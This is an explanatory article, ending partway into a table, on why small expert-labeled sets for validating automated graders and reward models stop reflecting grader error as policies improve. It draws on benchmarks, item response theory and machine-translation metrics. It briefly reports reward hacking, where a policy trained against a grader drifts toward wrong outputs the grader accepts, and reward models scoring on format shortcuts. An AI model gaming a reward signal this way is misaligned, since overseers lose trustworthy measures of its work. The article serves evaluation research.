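# Why expert-labeled sets for checking automated graders go stale as models improve

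## How a small expert-labeled set is used to check an automated grader

An automated grader is a program that scores a language model's outputs in place of a person. Developers use graders to measure what a model can do and, in reinforcement learning, to reward a model for its better answers. Both uses require more scores than experts could supply. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write proofs for olympiad mathematics problems. Each training batch held 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the grader had to score 1,024 proofs per batch.

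Many graders are themselves language models, and they make mistakes. To measure how often, experts label a small set of outputs by hand, the developer runs the grader on the same outputs, and someone compares the two sets of verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of an international network of government bodies for AI measurement, calls for this check "on a representative sample" wherever a program does the scoring. But the labeled set stays the same while the model whose outputs are being graded keeps changing, so the sample may stop being representative.

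### Policy, grader and trusted set

The model under training or evaluation is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model policy as one that takes a prompt and produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. An output sampled from the current policy is an *on-policy output*. Each training step changes the distribution slightly, so outputs sampled before that step are, strictly speaking, off-policy.

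There are several kinds of automated grader. A judge model is a general-purpose language model given instructions, often a rubric, for marking answers. A verifier takes a problem and an answer and returns "accept" or "reject". A reward model returns a number, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

The *trusted set* is the small, fixed collection of expert-labeled examples used to check the grader. Each *item* in it consists of one prompt, one output (or a pair of outputs to compare) and the expert's label. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call it a golden set, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, call it a calibration dataset. The set can be very small. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training models against written rubrics, chose its grader based on results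 on 40 sampled responses. Qu and colleagues had 438 human-graded proofs, but these answered only 22 different problems.

### Comparing the verdicts with the labels

A grader that only accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right outputs it rejects. Many papers instead report the true-negative rate, or specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, and the true-positive rate, or sensitivity, which is one minus the false-negative rate.

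Suppose an expert-labeled set holds 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the grader accepts 95 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is 10%. It agrees with the expert on 185 of the 200 answers (95 right and 90 wrong), so its accuracy is 92.5%.

A grader's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, one of the researchers labeled 504 answers without seeing the verdicts of two automated graders. After weighting, a DeepSeek model agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. But when they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. When the researchers re-scored every compressed model with Claude, the scores rose by four to fifteen points.

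Accuracy also depends on the proportion of right and wrong outputs in the set. Collot and colleagues at Meta describe a case with 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are safety violations that a grader should flag. Judge A flags 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B flags 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the items are harmless. A grader that cleared everything would score 91.7%. They recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which gives each class equal weight whatever its size. A scores higher on that measure, 81% to 75%.

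They have a further reason for preferring it. Let x be the true share of violations in a model's responses. The share that the grader reports is then

reported share = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where TPR and FPR are the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates. If two models differ by Δx in truth, the grader reports a difference of (TPR − FPR) · Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, is how much of a real difference survives the grading. A true gap of ten points comes out as about six with Judge A and about five with Judge B. Balanced accuracy is simply (J + 1)/2, so both measures put graders in the same order.

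Some graders return a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which an output passes. Raising the threshold passes fewer wrong outputs but rejects more right ones. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the *AUC* is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half), so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means every right output scores above every wrong one. Because AUC measures only the ordering, a grader with an excellent AUC can still have a bad false-positive rate at the threshold in use. When the items are pairs, the usual measure is the share of pairs that the grader orders the same way as the expert.

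### Ranking candidates and certifying the grader in use

A trusted set does two jobs, which are worth keeping apart because a set can fail at one and still manage the other.

One use of an expert-labeled set is to rank candidate graders before the developer chooses one. *Eat Your Precision* compared five language models and kept the one whose judgments correlated best with the reference judgments, at r = 0.714 on average. Qu and colleagues ranked prompts as well as models. Their proofs are marked from 0 to 7, and they measured the average gap between the grader's marks and the reference marks, after subtracting each problem's mean mark. On the human-graded proofs, five grading prompts for the same model produced gaps between 1.21 and 1.57, and they chose the prompt with the smallest gap.

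Only items on which two candidate graders disagree can separate them, because an item on which they give the same verdict adds the same amount to both scores. For ranking, the *discriminating power* of a trusted set is its ability to give the better grader a reliably higher score, which requires enough items that the better grader gets right and the worse one gets wrong. Qu and colleagues also built a second set from 60 of their training problems, with solutions by their untrained base model and by a larger one. On this set the gap ranged only from 1.16 to 1.19 across three grader configurations, and they chose the cheapest. The narrow range could mean that the graders are equally good or that the items can't distinguish them. The reference marks in this set came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so a mistake that all the graders shared with it would not show.

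A good rank also doesn't guarantee a good training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy at ordering pairs often correlates poorly with the performance of the models trained on them, partly because some ordering mistakes don't harm training. The paper proposes variants of accuracy that weight mistakes by their harm, and these usually correlate better, though sometimes still weakly.

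The other job is to certify the error rate of the grader already in use, so that people can interpret its scores. Lee and colleagues use the two error rates to correct a reported pass rate:

true share right = (share accepted − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR),

where FNR is the false-negative rate. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026) the rates serve a pass-or-fail decision. The developer wants evidence that a model's failure rate lies below some limit, and the procedure converts that limit into one on the failures that the grader reports. With a grader that flags 90% of failures and, wrongly, 10% of sound outputs, a limit of 5% on true failures becomes a limit of 14% on flagged ones.

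When a labeled set is used to certify a grader, its discriminating power is how well it exposes the grader's current mistakes. A set has this power if a grader that accepts half of the policy's wrong outputs would score visibly worse on it than a grader that accepts a tenth of them. To show that difference, the set must include the kinds of wrong outputs the policy produces now. Older items may still rank candidate graders correctly even when the error rates measured on them no longer match the grader's error rates in daily use.

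### Questions and responses

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a grader's input into two parts. The *question distribution* is the mix of questions, including their subjects and difficulty. The *response distribution* is the mix of outputs that a given policy produces, including its style, capability and the quirks of its model family. Either can shift without the other, as when users bring new questions or developers release more capable models. Even if a developer never changes the prompts, the response distribution shifts during training, because training is meant to change the model's outputs.

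An error rate therefore describes a grader's performance on a particular source of outputs. Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy relative to a stated distribution of output pairs. They point out that during training, the reward model scores only on-policy outputs for the training prompts. If these differ substantially from the contents of an existing benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark "may be misleading". *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself a benchmark for reward models, likewise lists on- and off-policy considerations as something to weigh alongside the score.

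A grader's error rates can differ widely between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to the same pool of multiple-choice questions. On engineering questions, it accepted about 36% of Gemma 3 12B's wrong answers and about 20% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology questions, it rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers and 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler chose the two models because they were about equally accurate, so gaps like these can occur without a difference in overall ability.

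The labels came from the benchmark's answer key, and the grader saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter, so part of the gap may reflect how fully each model writes out its steps. The effect also varies with the grader. Another grader, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 11% and 9% of the wrong engineering answers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Still, ignoring which model produced the answers can cause large errors. On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers alone, Gemma came out 33 points behind, which was further from the true difference than the uncorrected scores were.

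Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates are the same on the calibration items and the new outputs, because the grader and its prompt don't change. Under that assumption, the correction still works when the share of right answers changes. This is an advantage because they expect calibration sets to remain fixed while test data keeps arriving. Collot and colleagues make the same assumption for comparisons between models and list it as a limitation. In Fiedler's figures, the assumption fails between two models of similar strength.

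### The same grader on a better policy

After months of training have produced a better policy, the developer runs the grader with 92.5% accuracy on 1,000 of the new policy's outputs, 900 of which are right. The grader accepts 855 of the right outputs, the same 95% as before. But the 100 wrong outputs are more plausible than the wrong answers in the trusted set, and the grader accepts 50 of them.

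| | Trusted set | Outputs of the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 100 | 900 |
| Right outputs that the grader accepts | 95 | 855 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that the grader accepts | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 72.5% |

The grader's false-positive rate has grown fivefold, from 10% to 50%, but its accuracy has fallen by only two points, a drop few people would investigate. The drop is small because nine in ten outputs are now right, so the grader's performance on wrong outputs counts for only a tenth of its accuracy: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If the false-positive rate had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen to 94.5%.

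The pass rate doesn't reveal the problem either. The grader accepts 905 of the 1,000 outputs, which is close to the true 90% only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel. A developer who applies Lee and colleagues' correction with the trusted set's error rates gets (90.5 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 94.7%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 90.5%.

Balanced accuracy, at 72.5%, does show the change, but computing it requires expert labels on the new outputs. The grader will score 92.5% on the old items however often the developer repeats the test, because neither the grader nor the items have changed.

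A trusted set is *stale* when the grader error rates measured on it no longer hold for on-policy outputs. People also use the word more loosely for a set that no longer distinguishes between graders. Sets go stale in three ways. First, they saturate, meaning that every serious candidate grader scores near the top and the set can no longer rank them. Second, a stronger policy makes new kinds of error that the old items do not contain. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models' errors are also harder for graders to detect. Third, training against a grader pushes the policy toward wrong outputs that the grader accepts, since these earn as much reward as right ones.

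## Items that every grader gets right

As graders improve, they get more of a fixed set's items right and disagree on fewer of them. A trusted set can therefore stop being useful for ranking graders even if all its labels are correct. Educational testing has a formula for how much each item still contributes to the ranking.

### How much an easy item tells

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, explains test results by the ability of the person and the properties of each question. Its two-parameter model works for graders too. The probability that a grader gets an item right is

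P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the grader's skill, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a paper on a dataset for education research, defines difficulty as the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the item separates students of high ability from students of low ability. The larger a is, the more steeply P climbs as skill passes b.

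The model also gives the precision with which an item measures skill. When θ rises slightly, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P). The result itself, right or wrong, varies by chance with variance P(1 − P). An item is informative if a small change in skill moves P a lot compared with this chance variation, so statisticians define its information as the squared rate divided by the variance:

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P).

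An item provides the most information, 0.25a², when the grader has an even chance of getting it right. If the grader gets it right 99% of the time, the item provides 0.0099a², about 1/25 as much.

| Grader's chance of being right | Information (in units of a²) | Items needed to match one item at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
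| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the skill estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a hundred items that a grader has a 50% chance of getting right give a standard error of 0.2. If the chance is 99%, a hundred items give a standard error of 1, and reaching 0.2 would take about 2,500.

P depends on the grader as well as the item. Judge models from 2026 may almost always be right on an item that those from 2023 got right about half the time, so a set can lose most of its information even though nobody has changed it. The formula is also symmetric, so an item that every grader gets wrong is as useless for ranking graders as one that every grader gets right.

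Suppose one grader scores 97% on 500 items (15 mistakes) and another scores 98% (10 mistakes). If they made their mistakes independently, the one-point difference has a standard error of about one point and a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 2.9 points.

Both graders judged the same items, so a sharper test looks only at the items on which they differ. The evidence for the second grader is strongest if its 10 mistakes are all among the first grader's 15. The two then differ on five items, and the second grader is right on all five. But if the graders were equally good, one or the other would be right on all five such items about 6% of the time (2 × 1/32). That is above the usual 5% threshold, and the evidence is weaker if the mistakes overlap less.

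The same two graders would be easy to tell apart on harder items. In the two-parameter model with a = 1, scores of 97% and 98% imply a skill gap of 0.42. Assuming no guessing, that gap would produce scores of about 45% and 55% on 500 items with a difficulty midway between the two graders' skill levels, a difference of more than three standard errors.

Some benchmarks contain many items that don't distinguish one grader from another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test graders. Before fitting their statistical model, they dropped the items on which every generative model gave the same answer, along with a few where the most common answer was tied or invalid. This removed about 20% of RewardBench, the best-known benchmark for reward models, including nearly a third of its safety items. It also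 removed 12% of RM-Bench, 3% of JudgeBench and 1% of RewardBench 2.

Across all seven benchmarks, the models were right on most of the items where they all agreed. The models dated from 2023 to 2026 and ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest commercial systems. Among the strong graders alone, the share of items with unanimous answers must be at least as high.

Even the items that strong graders get wrong may not distinguish them from each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judge models on RewardBench and found that frontier judges, built on the strongest models available, were more accurate than open-weight ones but had more mistakes in common. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was 0.07.

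Two judges that are each 95% accurate on 500 items would disagree on about 48 of them if their mistakes were independent, but on only about 28 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.42. The experiment doesn't show why the mistakes overlap, and some of the shared mistakes may be correct verdicts on mislabeled items.

### RewardBench above 95%

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models and soon became the standard one. Each item is a pair of outputs that a reward model must rank, and the items cover chat, safety and reasoning.

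By May 2025 the top models exceeded 95%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, judged the benchmark "no longer relevant" for comparing the strongest reward models. They cited the little room left for scores to improve and artifacts of the benchmark's construction. In the math items, the right output gave its answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command, while the wrong output gave its answer after the words "# Answer". A reward model could score well by preferring one format, without checking the math. GPT-4 had chosen the better output for some of the harder chat items, which favored reward models trained on data from GPT-4.

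Such clues make an item easy for reasons unrelated to the skill it should measure. RM-Bench shows how large the effect can be by presenting right and wrong answers in different styles. Style favors the right answer in its easy pairs, while in its hard pairs the right answer is terse and the wrong one is detailed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model from 2024, scored 94.3% on RewardBench. In the RM-Bench results that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, it scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than chance.

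Some of those hard pairs are open to dispute. Land and Bikel note that a reader may dislike the forced brevity of the right answer more than the flaw in the wrong one, and their method flagged almost a third of the hard chat pairs as likely mislabels. But the gap between 88.9% and 42.1% is too wide for disputed labels alone to explain.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Over the whole range, the scores rose together. But as models climbed from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench, their results on the other benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes worsened and sometimes stayed the same. This suggests that RewardBench gains in that range don't reliably reflect general skill.

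In Liu and colleagues' results, a developer who chose by RewardBench alone would have ranked three graders in the opposite order from their average scores on six newer benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0% on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on the newer benchmarks. GPT-4o, working as a judge, scored 86.7% on RewardBench but averaged 67.7, and it did better than the Gemma model on four of the six. One of the team's own reward models, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on RewardBench and averaged 68.6.

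Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Such models tend to make the same mistakes, so even fewer items distinguish them.

### A harder replacement

*RewardBench 2* aims to restore the missing headroom. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had typed to a chatbot and that no earlier benchmark had used. None of the prompts overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models, so shared prompts can't explain a link between scores on the benchmark and results on those evaluations.

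People wrote some of the outputs, and 20 models produced the rest. In the factuality domain, the team kept an output only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. The team used programs to check the instruction-following outputs. For math, it took a majority vote among sampled answers and then verified every item by hand.

In most items, a grader must pick the one right output among four. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time, instead of 50% with a pair, so each item is more informative. In the two-parameter model with a floor added for guessing, a pair provides at most 0.09a² of information and a choice of four at most 0.155a², about 1.7 times as much. Questions in the ties domain instead have several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow, and a reward model must score all of them above every wrong one without strongly favoring any of the right ones.

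How a benchmark's builders produce the wrong outputs also affects difficulty. For factuality, the team collected some wrong outputs that models had produced naturally and others from models told to insert subtle errors. Items with only natural errors were the hardest. Reward models were good at spotting planted errors, so a trusted set full of them can make a grader look better than it is. The team used both kinds because natural errors alone yielded too few items.

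Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. The four-way format explains only part of the drop. A reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly would rank the right output above three wrong ones about 86% of the time (0.95³) if the three comparisons were independent. The actual figure would be higher, because the comparisons share the same right output and so tend to succeed together. The format therefore accounts for at most about nine points, and the rest must come from harder prompts and outputs.

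A hard benchmark is useful only if its scores predict performance elsewhere. The first test of this used best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N outputs and the reward model picks the one to keep. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven evaluations, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2*.

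The team deliberately used a weak model to generate the 16 answers. When they tried stronger models, more of the answers were right, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked, and the results did less to distinguish good reward models from bad ones. The items used to test the benchmark had become too easy for the model answering them, rather than for the graders.

In the second test, the team trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the results on nine tasks. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1.

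| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same model family as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Different base model or different training prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine matched reward models differ by 19 points in benchmark score but by little more than one in training result. Mismatched reward models have the highest benchmark scores, yet every mismatched model improved the policy less than any matched one did. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is about 0.72 across all 17 models, but about −0.72 when the three deliberately bad models are excluded.

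The positive figure thus depends on graders that no developer would consider using. The benchmark can help a developer avoid a very bad reward model, but among acceptable ones its ranking doesn't predict which will train the best policy. The team found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench. It recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's model family, because using the top model as is may not work.

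### Scores by late 2026

Top scores on the newer benchmarks have approached the maximum at different speeds, and on RM-Bench they did so within a year. In early 2025 the best score was about 70%, with 56% on the hard pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues raised the overall score to 82.4% that spring. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million pairs later reached 96.0%, with 93.5% on the hard pairs, according to the results in *Patterning in Practice*.

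Graders have more room to improve on JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 73.7% on it in 2025. In June 2026, *Skill-RM*, which gives a language model a structured procedure for evaluating outputs, reported 85.2%. Its best result on *RewardBench 2* was 85.0%, barely above the 84.1% that was the top score in that benchmark's own results table in 2025.

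The average on *RewardBench 2* hides large differences between domains. The model that scored 84.1% overall got 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. Two of the six domains were therefore close to saturation from the start, and they make up a third of the average.

That model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also shows that scores on a hard set can be misleadingly high. On items that Land and Bikel flagged as mislabeled, it agreed with the faulty label 78% of the time, while other reward models did so 38% of the time. A grader with better judgment should disagree with wrong labels more often, so the high agreement suggests that the model had learned the labels or the habits of the people and programs that produced them. Its training data came from public preference datasets, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't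 inspect that data, so they treat the finding as a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination.

Researchers have been slow to stop using the original RewardBench. *RightDiff*, a November 2026 paper on training reward models, still uses it and includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, in its comparison. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses *RewardBench 2* and four other newer benchmarks but compares its method with the same two judges. When scores on a benchmark are already near the maximum, comparing a new grader with older ones makes its lead look larger than it would against current ones.

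### The older case of machine translation

Translation researchers, who call their graders metrics, ran into this problem years before reward models existed. The most famous metric, BLEU (2002), counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which people rate each system's translations, and the organizers check how closely the metrics' scores match those ratings.

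At WMT 2019, each translation system had one average human rating and one score from each metric. The organizers computed the correlation between the two across systems, so each system served as one item. WMT had switched from Spearman's rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014 because rank correlation penalized metrics for swapping systems of almost equal quality. Pearson's correlation penalizes these swaps less, but it gives great weight to extreme cases.

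The leading metrics reached correlations of around 0.9 over all systems. The organizers then repeated the calculation, dropping the weaker systems step by step. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and it approached zero or turned negative when only the best four systems were left. This seemed to show that metrics could tell good systems from bad ones but not from each other.

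Some decline would occur even with a metric that worked equally well at every level of quality. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of true quality among the systems and e is the spread of the metric's errors. If r is 0.9 over all systems and the best few have only a fifth of the original spread, r falls to 0.38 with no change in e. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. The metric is no worse than before, but its errors are now large compared with the differences it has to detect.

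Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined the WMT 2019 result more closely. If metrics failed on high-quality translation, the decline in correlation should have been sharpest in the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. Correlation fell in two of those pairs, stayed level for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

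They then replaced the shrinking group with a window of fixed size that moved from the worst systems to the best. For German to English with a window of four, BLEU scores correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth (r = 1), and perfectly negatively on those ranked first to fourth (r = −1). Changing one system was enough to reverse the correlation, so it doesn't measure much.

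They found no consistent link between system quality and correlation across language pairs, but concluded that 10 to 15 systems per pair were too few to settle the question. When the systems in a group differ by less than the uncertainty in their human ratings, the order of the ratings is partly due to chance, and no metric could match it reliably.

Mathur and colleagues also found that the high correlations over all systems were suspect. A system far worse than the rest can dominate a Pearson correlation, because almost any metric will give it a low score. They identified outliers by how far their human ratings were from the median, then recomputed the correlations without them. Two of the 22 English to German systems were outliers.

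| Metric (English to German) | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text and needs no human reference, looked like an excellent metric until the outliers were removed, after which its scores had no relation to human judgment. Removing the outliers also widened ESIM's lead over BLEU from 0.02 to 0.12. These outliers were terrible translation systems, and they have the same effect as easy items on RewardBench. Every grader handles them correctly, so all scores rise and the gaps between them shrink.

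Removing outliers can also raise the agreement. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics rated one bad system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The high rating was a real failure of the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

Testing whether metrics get worse as systems get better required more data. In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) collected Google Translate output every week from May 2018 to March 2024, which gave them 56 to 63 distinct versions for each of 12 language pairs. They had no human ratings, so they assumed that newer versions were better, since companies usually test changes on people before release. They compared versions less than a year apart and counted a metric as correct whenever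 it scored the newer one higher.

Over windows of 36 versions, each metric's accuracy declined over time in at least seven of the 12 language pairs and stayed level or rose in the others. For English to German, metrics trained on human ratings became more accurate, while BLEU and similar word-matching metrics became less accurate.

This partly supports the original WMT finding, but restriction of range could produce the same pattern. If Google Translate improved more slowly in later years, versions a few months apart would have been closer in quality and harder for any metric to rank. Wu and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they could not rule this out.

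By then the test material had become a concern too. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that human raters almost always gave the best system for each language at WMT 2024 between 90 and 100 points out of 100. The top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors. The paper proposes using models that predict difficulty to pick harder texts from a larger collection.

The organizers of the 2025 WMT translation competition subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The competition covered 30 language pairs, and the organizers gave participants longer documents without dividing them into sentences.

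A comparison from September 2026 suggests that the test sets did get harder. For *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a translation model, people marked the errors of one strong system on the WMT 2024 and WMT 2026 test sets. For widely used languages, the older set was nearly solved and the newer one was much harder, though its texts about software were still easy. The two evaluations were done in different months, with slightly different raters and instructions, but the report argues that this had little effect on the count of major errors.

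The same report says that when errors become rare, as on an easy set, differences in scores from xCOMET, a widely used neural metric, depend more on the metric's bias toward certain wording than on actual mistakes. An easy set can therefore mislead a developer as well as leave a choice undecided. If two translation systems both make almost no errors, the metric will still score one higher, possibly only because of its phrasing.

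### When a high score means a good grader

A score of 97% is hard to interpret without knowing what a poor grader would get on the same items. If a small or outdated model gets 95%, the items are easy and the two-point gap may be luck. If it gets 60%, the grader with 97% has done something difficult. On RewardBench, a model with 0.6 billion parameters came within ten points of the leaders. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, well-known reward models from 2024 scored between about 42% and 63%, so later scores above 90% reflect real improvement, unless the newer models had learned the benchmark's labels.

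A crude rule, such as always preferring the longer output or the one with its answer in a box, works well as a poor grader because it doesn't understand the question. If it scores well, a high score from a grader under evaluation may come from the same shortcut.

Easy items are acceptable in a set used to certify a grader already in use. If experts label a random sample of the policy's current outputs and the grader agrees with 97% of the labels, it is right about roughly 97% of the outputs it scores, even if a much simpler grader would do as well. Replacing the easy items with hard ones would lower that figure and make it a worse measure of the grader's accuracy in daily use. Similarly, a score of 85% on *RewardBench 2* doesn't mean that a grader misjudges 15% of a policy's outputs, because the benchmark uses prompts selected for difficulty and has three wrong answers for every right one,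 and few policies produce outputs like that.

A set for ranking graders needs items near the limit of their skill, while a set for certifying a grader needs items in the proportions the policy produces. A high score on a fair sample of the policy's current outputs shows that the grader is accurate on those outputs, even if they are easy to grade. On any other set, a high score is good evidence only if weaker graders do badly on it and its wrong outputs resemble the policy's current mistakes.

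## Stronger models make mistakes that graders miss

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are harder to spot. Weak models make arithmetic errors, contradict themselves or stop before reaching an answer. A stronger model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason correctly from it, so the whole solution reads well.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The answer is 13/18, because the sum is even in 26 of the 36 cases: the 25 in which both numbers are odd and the one in which both are 2. Llama-3.1-8B sorted the cases correctly but then added the odd-sum cases to the total and concluded that the sum is always even. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out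 13/18 itself.

GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people pick 2. Its later steps followed correctly from that mistake and led to 25/36. The same grader accepted this answer and repeated GPT-4o's false claim that both numbers must be odd. Its verdict on Llama's answer shows that it could solve the problem, but this time it followed GPT-4o's argument.

### Fifteen models as policies and graders

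To see how general this is, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models grade answers by all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems covered math (2,347), academic knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The graders received the problem and the full answer but no answer key, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

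A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so comparing all their wrong answers would mix the effect of model strength with that of problem difficulty. The team therefore used only problems that every model had failed at least once, and measured how many wrong answers the graders rejected. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer per model, and they repeated the draw eight times.

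In all three domains, nearly every grader caught a smaller share of the stronger models' mistakes. On the same math problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 83% of the wrong answers from two models whose true accuracy differed by ten points, the measured gap would be less than two points. Graders were much more reliable on right answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and the share approached 100% for the strongest models.

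The team also tested the explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, defined as self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the smaller the share of its wrong answers that contained such errors. GPT-4.1-mini may overlook errors in well-written text, but checking for a few specific errors is easier than judging a whole solution.

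Even when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B ran in thinking mode, writing long chains of reasoning before a verdict, they caught fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. The trend held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and under two other grading prompts, one of which required the grader to solve the problem first.

The effect matters when developers use a grader to filter answers. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

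### Summaries and explanations

Research on automatic summarization had already found signs of the same problem. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets of model-written summaries that people had checked against the source articles into a benchmark called AggreFact. It groups the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The newest, such as BART and PEGASUS, were the best fine-tuned summarizers of their time.

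The team tested nine automated graders on summaries from two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum. These are the balanced accuracies of five of them, where 50 is equivalent to guessing:

| Grader | CNN/DM, oldest models | CNN/DM, newest models | XSum, oldest models | XSum, newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
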